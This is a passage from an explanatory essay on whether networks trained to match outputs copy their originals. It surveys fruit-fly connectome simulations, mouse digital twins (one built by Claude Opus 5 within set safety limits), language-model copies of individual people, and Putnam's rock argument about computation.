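Kumar and colleagues used networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's position as input and outputs that point's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the program then varied the networks behind them. One visitor's line of pictures had led to a skull. The researchers trained a network of the same design, starting from random weights,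 on the colour of every point until its skull looked identical to the original.

The two networks were very different inside. The original computed the pattern for one side of the skull and used it for both, and separate units controlled features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained copy was a patchwork in which the two sides matched only at the last step, and changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The researchers offered an "(imperfect) analogy" in which the original stands for a human brain and the copy for a language model trained to mimic it.

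This shows that matching all of a system's outputs need not reproduce its mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about what usually happens. The networks were tiny, the researchers analysed only three pictures in depth, and breeding had given the originals an unusually tidy internal structure. Training also put little pressure on the copy to learn the rule of symmetry, because the data included the right colour for every point and the copy had spare units to store the details. A network trained on part of a mouse's life must handle situations outside its training data, which favours general rules.

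The difference would start to matter once the copy had to learn. Learning changes a network's weights, and the same small changes that give the original a new expression would spoil the copy's face. So a patchwork copy of a mouse might behave correctly at first and then develop quite differently from the original.

*Distilled Circuits* (2025) found that in ordinary distillation, too, a student may reproduce its teacher's predictions by different internal means. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tried to prevent this by training students to match chosen internal parts of the teacher as well as its outputs. These students used mechanisms more like the teacher's and did better than students trained on outputs alone. But the researchers had to know which parts of the teacher produced its behavior, and Steven Byrnes thinks neuroscientists need that kind of knowledge before they can upload anyone.

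#### Evidence that networks grow alike

Other research suggests that large networks become similar inside without anyone training them to match. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared way of representing the world, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Researchers can test this by giving two networks the same 1,001 items, such as pictures for one and their captions for the other. For each item, they list the ten others that produce the most similar activity in each network, then count how many appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would share, on average, 10/1,000, or 1 per cent, of each list by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as networks became more capable.

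Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items give higher chance scores to networks with more units per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more opportunities to match by chance.

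To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their captions, then measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared. Networks still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best match over many layers can itself remove a real trend. The evidence for shared neighbours is therefore good, but it is still unclear whether the overall arrangement converges.

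This result and Kumar's can both be right, because two networks may both place cats near dogs and far from lorries while computing these positions in different ways. Convergence is also evidence about what networks have in common, much of which presumably comes from the world they all learn about. It supports Gwern's hope that a model could learn the shared part of many brains at once, but it doesn't help with the part that makes one mouse different from another. Internal similarity also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. On a standard measure of overall similarity, Stanton's students scored around 0.9 out of 1 against their teachers, but the students still disagreed with their teachers about nearly a quarter of the test pictures.

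## How well learned copies of animals' brains perform

Researchers have copied animals' brains in two main ways. Some start from a wiring map and add simple rules for how neurons behave. Others record an animal and fit a network to the recordings. The fruit fly is the best test of the first method, because its wiring map is complete.

### A fly's brain built from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's central brain into a working model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They did not train it, so it shows how much the wiring can do without any learning from behaviour. Every neuron follows the same two equations, in which v is its voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts and g is the input it is receiving:

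dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

The input, g, fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest more slowly. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards if it excites others and downwards if it inhibits them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. For a single pulse to make a resting neuron fire, it would have to arrive through about 162 synapses, so neurons usually need repeated pulses or several active neighbours. The researchers were free to choose only the 0.275 figure, and took the other numbers from the map, earlier measurements and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

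In every simulation, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated a motor neuron called MN9, which helps to extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube). After the connection strengths were shuffled at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on how strongly particular neurons connect.

They then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 per cent, so a more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false alarm.

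The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to weak salt, would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Experiments on living flies confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The model mispredicts the effects of some inhibitory neurons because every neuron in it is silent until something stimulates it. Switching on an inhibitory neuron alone therefore has no effect in the model, whereas in a real fly it may quieten a second inhibitory neuron and so release a third. The model's predictions were also wrong for a type of neuron in the fly's feeding circuit that seems to signal with neuropeptides, chemicals the model leaves out. This is probably an example of the problem with chemical signals that Rosa Cao worries about.

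### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, connected this brain model to a simulated fly's body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds.

1. Events in a virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Virtual dust, for instance, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
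2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses next.

In Eon's video, a simulated fly walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, walks on and eats. Separate controllers, rather than the brain model, work out how to move its six legs. Engineers had already trained these controllers to imitate real flies. Eon compares the command neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. A real fly has more than a thousand command neurons, but Eon used only a few and manually set how strongly each should affect the body. The video also shows activity in a model of the fly's visual system, which Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it had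 little influence on what the fly did.

The company's chief executive was less cautious, claiming "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The figure matches one in Shiu and colleagues' earlier paper, where 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Those predictions were mostly about which neurons respond to a taste or touch and which trigger a movement, so the score does not measure how often the simulated fly does what a real fly would do. Light experiments account for 106 of the predictions, and without them the score falls to 84 per cent.

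The Carboncopies Foundation objected that the trained body can hide the brain model's errors, because the walking controller turns even a badly timed signal from the brain into a normal step. The virtual world was also so simple that only one action may have made sense at each moment. A short list of rules (groom when dusty, eat on touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) could probably have produced a similar video.

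Shiu partly agreed, accepting in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy" and saying he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. The demonstration showed that a brain model built from a connectome can select among several behaviours in a closed loop, but not how closely its choices match a real fly's.

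### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington posted a paper about what they called a "digital sphinx". They gave a simulated fly's body the brain of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons and no legs.

Brunton's team set the strengths of the worm's connections using the number of synapses between each pair of neurons and the chemical each neuron releases. They randomly assigned signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. They trained only this network, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Movements like those of real walking flies earned higher scores.

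The sphinx walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between the legs, although a worm's brain surely contains no instructions for walking on six legs. The worm's neurons supplied varied, changing activity, and the trained network learned to turn it into steps. Realistic movement in such a system is therefore no evidence that the brain model is correct.

*The digital sphinx* appeared in eLife with comments from three reviewers. All three found the warning useful, and one called it an "existence proof" that a trained network can match outputs without emulating the internal dynamics. But they wanted more evidence about why the network worked. Brunton and her colleagues had suggested that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's, and one reviewer asked them to test one, along with a shuffled version of the worm's connectome.

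The other two reviewers questioned whether the worm's brain was irrelevant. Worms crawl by bending from side to side, so their circuits can produce rhythms, and walking is also rhythmic. The trained network might have used this real feature of the worm. If so, the method could fail for behaviour that depends less on rhythm, such as navigating by sight. One of them also asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not known it from the start. A fly's brain in the same place would have produced an equally convincing walk.

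The sphinx and Eon's fly connected brain to body differently. Eon's fly used controllers that had already been trained to walk and were directed by signals from a few chosen neurons, whereas the sphinx's trained network took input from the worm's motor neurons and controlled each joint. Both need the same control experiment, in which researchers replace the brain with a random or shuffled one, keep everything else the same, repeat any training and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Shiu and colleagues did this for the feeding circuit on its own, and shuffling the connection strengths almost always abolished the response. It is not known how much of the behaviour in Eon's video would have remained with a random or shuffled brain.

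### When the real wiring helps

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made this comparison with their own system, FlyGM. They used the fly's connectome as the layout of an artificial network and kept its connections fixed. Training could adjust a short list of numbers describing each neuron, the rule neurons use to update their activity, and the links to the body's senses and muscles.

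FlyGM first learned by distillation, copying the actions of an ordinary network that other researchers had trained to imitate real flies. It then improved by reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained three other networks in the same way. The first was a rewired version of FlyGM in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners. The second had the same number of neurons and connections as FlyGM, but the connections were placed entirely at random. The third was an ordinary layered network with more adjustable parameters than FlyGM. The table gives each network's error, in degrees, in controlling the simulated fly's orientation.

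| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn, 3 cm/s | Sharp turn, 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring (FlyGM) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Rewired | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layers | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring reduced the error by 28 to 39 per cent compared with the rewired version, and FlyGM also learned from its teacher faster than the others. The comparison might have been unfair, because FlyGM's connections varied in strength and those in the other two connectome-sized networks did not. But FlyGM still beat every alternative when the researchers removed its connection strengths.

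This supports Jacob Cannell's view that a suitable layout makes training more efficient, and that neuroscience can suggest one. It also agrees with the sphinx experiment, because the rewired fly could still walk, and a viewer might not notice a few degrees of error. Researchers saw the advantage of the real wiring only when they measured performance against a control.

But a good controller for a fly's body is not necessarily a copy of a fly. Training adjusted the properties of FlyGM's neurons to improve its movement, not to match measurements of real neurons. FlyGM also learned by imitating another artificial network, so even its behaviour came from flies only indirectly.

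### A twin of the mouse's visual cortex

For the mouse, whose connectome has not been fully mapped, researchers have made more progress by fitting networks to recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the animals watched films. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares the network to a flight simulator, because scientists could try experiments on it before using an animal.

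The network has four parts. One computes what the mouse's eye sees, given where the eye is pointing. Another represents the animal's state, using its running speed and pupil size. A large core combines these and extracts visual features. The last part, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity from the features at one place in the image.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of film and about 66,000 neurons. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity on material not used in training. Since a real neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same film, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. They therefore divided the network's correlation by an estimate of the best achievable correlation. If a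 perfect model could reach 0.5 and the network reached 0.3, the network's score would be 0.6.

With the shared core, less than half an hour of recording from a new mouse gave a median score above 0.65 on new films. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour to reach that score. The advantage also held for kinds of image absent from all the training data, such as moving dots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of film gave a score above 0.55, while the single-mouse networks needed over an hour.

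This is good evidence for part of Gwern's proposal to learn what many brains have in common and then fit only what sets one brain apart. But the individual part still needs about 4.6 million numbers for a mouse with 8,862 recorded neurons, because the readout uses 512 weights and two coordinates for each neuron. Most of these numbers probably record which neuron does which job, and only some may reflect anything the mouse has learned.

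The twin also captured something about the brain's structure. In one mouse, researchers had recorded more than 70,000 neurons and then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues used the network's readout weights, which it had learned from activity alone, to predict each neuron's anatomical type. They were right 32 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent by chance. In related work, the same weights helped to predict which neurons connect to each other, even after accounting for how close together they are. So learning from inputs and outputs can recover some information about mechanism, as Cannell claims. But these predictions fall far short of a wiring diagram, and an anatomist had to label some of the neurons before anyone could find this information in the weights.

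The twin copies how part of the mouse's brain responds to pictures. It does not predict what the mouse will do, and it needs the mouse's running speed as an input, so it could not control a virtual mouse by itself. Wang and colleagues held each mouse's head still and gave it no task. They say a fuller model would need animals that move freely and behave naturally.

Stanford researchers also plan to build a digital twin of the human brain. In the mouse experiment, the team used mice genetically altered so that their active neurons glow, and watched those neurons through a window in the skull. They cannot simply repeat this in humans, so a human twin would have to rely much more on coarse signals.

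### An AI that experiments on a mouse

Exin Therapeutics, a San Francisco start-up, tried coarse signals on a mouse in an experiment announced in December 2026. It connected Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, to a chamber holding a living mouse and asked the model to build a digital twin of the animal. *Claude Opus 5 взялся за клонирование живого мозга. Хватило 25 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the results published by Exin's chief executive, Gabriel Ocaña-Santero.

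Claude had 25 hours with the equipment over three nights. It could show pictures on four screens and play sounds, and it received the mouse's brain waves, muscle activity and movements, and video from above. The researchers set safety limits, such as a ban on rapid flashes that might cause a seizure, but let Claude choose the experiments and design the twin. Before each batch of trials, Claude used the twin to predict how the mouse would react. Afterwards, it compared the results with the predictions, corrected the twin and planned the next batch. On the third night alone, it ran 2,185 trials and retrained the twin 12 times.

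This digital twin is the closest attempt yet at the lo-fi mouse plan, since it combines behaviour with coarse brain recordings and uses no wiring map. It also improves on passive filming, because Claude could choose the trials that would best reveal the twin's errors. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) reports that the twin's predictions became more accurate each night.

The team tested the twin on 390 trials that were not in its training data. Antipov's report gives the first three correlations below, and 新智元's *Claude开始克隆大脑了！三夜造出“数字鼠”，黑客帝国既视感* (2026) gives the others.

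| What the twin predicted | Correlation with the mouse |
|---|---|
| How often a stimulus startles the mouse | 0.95 |
| How often it wakes the mouse | 0.91 |
| How often it starts the mouse moving | 0.78 |
| Neck muscle activity | 0.93 |
| Movement | 0.88 |
| Brain waves | 0.73 |

The 0.95 is the correlation between the predicted chance of a startle and how often the mouse was actually startled, not the share of reactions the twin got right. A twin that predicted startle rates of 10, 20 and 40 per cent for three sounds would have a perfect correlation of 1 even if the true rates were 20, 40 and 80 per cent. A high correlation can therefore hide underestimates, and Exin's twin did often underestimate how strongly the mouse would react.

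The twin was best with sounds and clearly worse with pictures and video. It reproduced the overall mix of slow and fast brain waves during sleep and waking, but was much worse at predicting how a stimulus would change them. It also had trouble with single trials and completely unfamiliar stimuli.

Exin used only one mouse, so it could not test whether the twin matched that mouse better than it matched others. Stanton and colleagues ran a similar test by comparing their student networks with teachers they had not been trained to imitate. Loud noises startle most mice, so a model of mice in general might have done nearly as well as the twin.

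### Disturbance and learning

Researchers have tested how a model responds to interference much more thoroughly for the fly's brain than for the mouse's.

| Model | What researchers compared | Interference or novelty tested | Can it learn by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain from the connectome | Responses of neurons; feeding and grooming | Switching neurons on and off | No |
| Eon's fly | A few recognisable behaviours | A simple virtual world | No |
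| Digital sphinx | Leg movements | None | No; only its interface was trained |
| FlyGM | Walking, turning and flight | Altered wiring | No, apart from its training |
| Mouse visual cortex | Activity of single neurons | New kinds of image | No |
| Exin's mouse | Reactions, muscle activity and brain waves | New trials | Only when Claude retrained it |

In the last column, "by itself" means that experience changes the model as it would change the animal. Andregg acknowledges that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories, because the strengths of its connections never change. A real fly also reacts differently when it is hungry, has just mated or has smelled the same odor before, and Eon Systems says its model mostly leaves out such changes.

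Nobody has shown that the models contain an individual's memories either. The fly's connectome may hold traces of what that fly had learned, but researchers didn't teach it anything before the scan that they could test for in the model. They could train the next fly to avoid a smell before scanning it, then check whether the model avoids the smell too.

The test is easier with a living mouse. Mice usually startle less at a harmless sound once they have heard it many times. Exin could stop retraining its twin, play the same new sound to the twin and the mouse a hundred times, and compare how quickly each gets used to it. If the mouse got used to the sound and the twin didn't, the twin would have copied the mouse's reactions but not its ability to learn from repeated sounds.

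## How well learned copies of individual people perform

Unlike a mouse, a person can answer questions, which is an advantage when copying them. Researchers take a large language model, which has learned a great deal about people, give it some information about one person and have it predict what that person would say or do. Nobody has trained a network on film of a whole human life.

### Two hours of conversation

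In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and their views on subjects such as race. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and work), took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To make the copies, the researchers gave a language model each participant's interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

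In the best-known result, the copies reproduced people's survey answers with 85 per cent accuracy. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this figure is the copies' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone answers 100 questions and later gives the same answer to 80 of them, a copy that matches 68 of the original answers scores 68/80, or 85 per cent, although it got 32 answers wrong.

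Dividing a copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable, as a similar correction was for the mouse's neurons, but scores can still exceed 100 per cent. Suppose you have an 80 per cent chance of saying yes each time you're asked a certain question. Two of your answers will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. A copy that always says yes will match you 80 per cent of the time and score 0.8 / 0.68 ≈ 118 per cent, even though it doesn't capture your uncertainty.

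The ratio also makes copies that know nothing about the person look better than they are. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the plain average accuracies. The last two columns here are calculated from those averages.

| What predicts the survey answers | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
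| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A copy given only age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| A copy given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| A copy given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The gap in the last column is the difference between the score from giving everyone the same answer and the score from the person's own retest. A copy made from a two-hour interview closes half of that gap. This is a real achievement, but a reader who saw only the 87 per cent figure could think the copy was nearly complete.

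Park and colleagues also checked whether the copies resembled their originals more than they resembled people in general. Copies given both the interview and the survey answers matched their originals on 73 per cent of questions, and matched a model given no information about the person on 64 per cent. Copies given only demographic facts were closer to that model, matching it on 75 per cent of questions and their originals on 61 per cent.

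Most of the benefit came from fairly little information. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary, which removed the person's way of speaking, lowered accuracy by less than a point. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, even if the student never mentions it.

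The copies did much worse at the games, in which players decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed copies' predictions were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. So two hours of someone talking about their life did not help to predict their choices in these games. Park and colleagues suggest that how people describe their values may not show how they act when something is at stake.

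### Twins on unfamiliar questions

A harder test uses questions unlike those used to build the copy. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used public data that Olivier Toubia and others had collected from more than 2,000 Americans, who had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. In Toubia's earlier study, digital twins built from these answers had reproduced people's responses 88 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news story or accept hiring by algorithm, and put the same questions to their twins.

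The twins were scored on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
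| Only the question | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Everything, including over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped to rank people, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between them.

Peng and colleagues' results differ from Park's partly because the two teams reported different kinds of correlation. Park's original study compared each person's answers with their copy's across many questions. Most people trust scientists more than they trust Congress, so a model that gave everyone identical answers could do quite well on that test without distinguishing between any two people. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people, one question at a time. The questions also differed. Some of Park's copies were given a person's answers to related survey questions,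 and someone's view of abortion in one situation is easier to predict if you know their view of it in another.

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins were wrong. Twins varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They leaned on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also more trusting than their originals and more comfortable with technology. Finally, they were too rational and too knowledgeable. They tended to answer questions correctly even when their originals did not. They also did not show the common human bias towards the default option in a new experiment, but showed it strongly in a famous version that was probably described in the language model's training data.

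A better language model might correct some of these faults, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the twins, whose best correlation in any version was 0.232. In Park's revision, the newer model improved survey accuracy by about four points but made no consistent difference to the games. The twins' personal data was also limited. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the same data and on up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Either 500 answers to standard psychological questions leave out most of what makes people respond differently to something new, or much of that difference is chance.

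### Centaur

Another approach is to train the language model on what people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, a model they published in *Nature* in 2025. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, their data contain more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Binz's team trained the language model Llama to predict each decision from the instructions and what the same person had done so far. Centaur is therefore a model of people in general that adjusts to an individual during an experiment. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique of the model, Centaur predicted choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

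Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people's choices by thinking as people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four of the tasks it was best at and replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A person who read this would press J, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised psychological models did. On two of the tasks it beat those models even when it saw only the previous choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* likewise attributes much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. These patterns can't explain all of Centaur's performance, because it did best in Liu and Ding's tests when it had the real instructions.

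Copying has a more serious problem when the model has to act for itself. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds on two slot machines and switches from the first to the second at round 55, after noticing that the first has stopped paying. The rule "they will do what they did last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first correctly, but the same rule never switches if it plays alone. An imitator's mistakes also tend to compound once it is acting alone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a similar task, with a standard learning model in place of the human player. Centaur predicted the player's next choice better than the original Llama did. But when it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted less well than Llama after the machines changed, and in some runs it never switched. In a card-sorting test that was not in its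 training data, Centaur made many more errors than people when the sorting rule changed.

In The New York Times (2025), Binz based his main argument that Centaur has learned something important about human thinking on a game like rock, paper, scissors. Human observers can work out the strategies of human players but struggle when a statistical equation generates the moves, and Centaur shows the same pattern. This is good evidence that Centaur is tuned to human behaviour in particular. However, a model that had only learned the habits people fall into when they make a series of choices would also do better with human players. Binz made the argument when Centaur was published, so he was not responding to the later experiments.

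*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 people and three general-purpose AI models from 2025 on 30 short psychological tasks. It recorded their scores and details of how they reached them, such as whether a player changes tactics after a loss. On 13 tasks the models scored about as well as people. A program given only the scores on those tasks could barely tell people from models (0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but one given the details reached 0.88.

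On three tasks that Centaur could attempt, the details of its behaviour differed from the human average by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for the best general model. So training on people's choices does teach a model some of how people choose. Training a model directly on the details reduced the gap to 0.22, but the advantage largely disappeared on tasks it had not practised.

### Copies that experts and friends can judge

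In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues reported an early test of whether a copy would convince someone who knew the original, which questionnaires cannot measure. They trained GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked it and Dennett the same ten philosophical questions. Experts on his work tried to pick out his answer to each question from a set that also contained four of the model's. They succeeded about half of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The model was primitive by current standards, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The test measured whether an answer sounded like Dennett, and an answer can sound like him while defending a view he would have rejected.

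The transhumanist writer Alexey Turchin has tried to copy himself using a language model. He wrote a book-length description of himself and gave it to the model with general instructions for playing a person, then repeatedly talked to the result and corrected it. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes the method, which is named after an idea in Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, where a man builds a model of himself to help his son after the father's death.

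He sorts facts about himself by how much they help predict what he says. His age and native language affect almost everything he says, so they belong in the main prompt, which the model uses for every answer. The name of his literature teacher matters only if somebody asks for it, so it goes in a separate searchable file. If too many minor memories are in the main prompt, the copy keeps bringing them up.

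After about a month's work on a copy of himself, Turchin estimated that it got 70 per cent of facts about his life right and captured 20 per cent of his "vibe", or style and personality. He put its ability to produce original ideas like his at close to zero. These estimates are weak evidence because Turchin was judging his own copy, but it is plausible that facts would be copied best and originality worst, since facts are easy to write down and few people could describe how they come up with ideas.

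Other enthusiasts for digital immortality record their lives with cameras and microphones, which is closer to the mouse plan. Turchin objects that the most important events in a life have often already happened, or take place in private or only in the person's head. He is right, but he underrates recordings, which can show behaviour that a person has not noticed or would not admit in a written self-portrait. Park's games suggest that the difference between self-description and behaviour matters. Park and colleagues propose adding observed behaviour to interviews, and mention earlier work in which a record of someone's everyday computer use helped a model predict what that person did later.

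### How many bits make a person

Gwern asks in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* how much information it would take to turn an average human brain into a particular person's. The answer depends on what has to be copied. Storing the state of every connection in a brain might take 8,000 terabytes. But in 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used tests of reading, picture recognition and recall to estimate that a person retains about 1.4 billion bits over 70 years, which is 175 megabytes, or about 46 million times less.

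Participants in Park's study spoke about 6,500 words in the average interview, which is about 52,000 bits at Gwern's rough figure of eight bits a word. This is about 1/27,000 of Landauer's estimate, yet it closed half of the gap on the survey. So little information was enough because the language model had already learned how people's traits go together. Given that someone is a retired farmer who goes to church twice a week, the model can predict fairly well dozens of answers that the person never gave.

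If a model gives an answer probability p, the answer's surprise is −log₂ p, which is the number of bits needed to record it. If the model predicts that 70 per cent of people like you would say yes, recording a yes from you takes 0.5 bits and recording a no takes 1.7. A copyist who has a general model of people therefore needs to record only what the model doesn't predict about you.

The same knowledge can hide how little a copy knows about the individual. A model that gives everyone the most common answer matches 59 per cent of the survey answers, and knowing the name of your first dog would hardly change a copy's average score over many questions. No general model could supply that name, and few questionnaires ask for it. If your sister asks the copy, it will probably make one up, as the model trained on a diary did. Researchers who want to measure what a copy knows about the individual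 should therefore choose questions that the general model answers badly, and count only the copy's improvement over that model.

Gwern also suggests that a person may be no more complex than the smallest system that can predict what they do, and that a kilobyte of test scores and similar facts would predict a good deal. The results from Peng's twins are a reason for caution, because each twin had about 128 kilobytes of answers, including results from many of the tests Gwern has in mind, yet the twins predicted poorly how people would differ on a new question. Broad facts about a person may predict broad outcomes, such as how long they stay in education, much better than single choices.

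### What words and choices leave out

An interview leaves out many skills, as well as memories the person doesn't mention. Landauer's estimate may also leave out those skills, because it is based on what people can recall or recognise. A violinist can tell an interviewer that she plays, but not how she adjusts the pressure of the bow. Copying that skill would require recordings of her movements and a body, real or simulated, to practise with.

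A copy built on a general language model also has abilities that the person lacks. Lee and colleagues' new network largely lost its teacher's hidden Korean, but a twin of an English speaker is built on a language model that can already speak Korean. Science (2025) reports critics' complaints that Centaur can remember far more digits than a person and respond at superhuman speed. To make a faithful copy, engineers have to reproduce the person's ignorance and limits, and telling a model to pretend not to know something does not do this reliably.

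This affects learning most. A twin can use what it hears in a conversation, but it learns from it as the language model does, not as the person would. Park's retest after two weeks measured how consistent people's answers were and didn't test learning. A direct test would be to teach a person and their twin the same unfamiliar card game and compare their mistakes from the first hand to the hundredth. The twin would pass only if it was slow to grasp the same rules, fell for the same tricks and improved at the same rate.

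## Whether a computation belongs to the machine or to its observer

Many functionalists hold that anything running the right program has the right mental states. This claim would mean very little if everything ran every program. Several philosophers have argued that something close to this is true, because whether a thing runs a program depends on how somebody interprets it. If so, engineers could not give a copy a mind by getting its program right, since there would be no fact about which program it runs.

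### How a rock can run a program

Hilary Putnam argued for functionalism in the 1960s but turned against it in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes and works through Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

We can compare a rock, watched from 12:00 to 12:07, with a program that switches between two states, A and B, every minute. Putnam argued that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it. We can call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s₁, the range in the second minute s₂, and so on.

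| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

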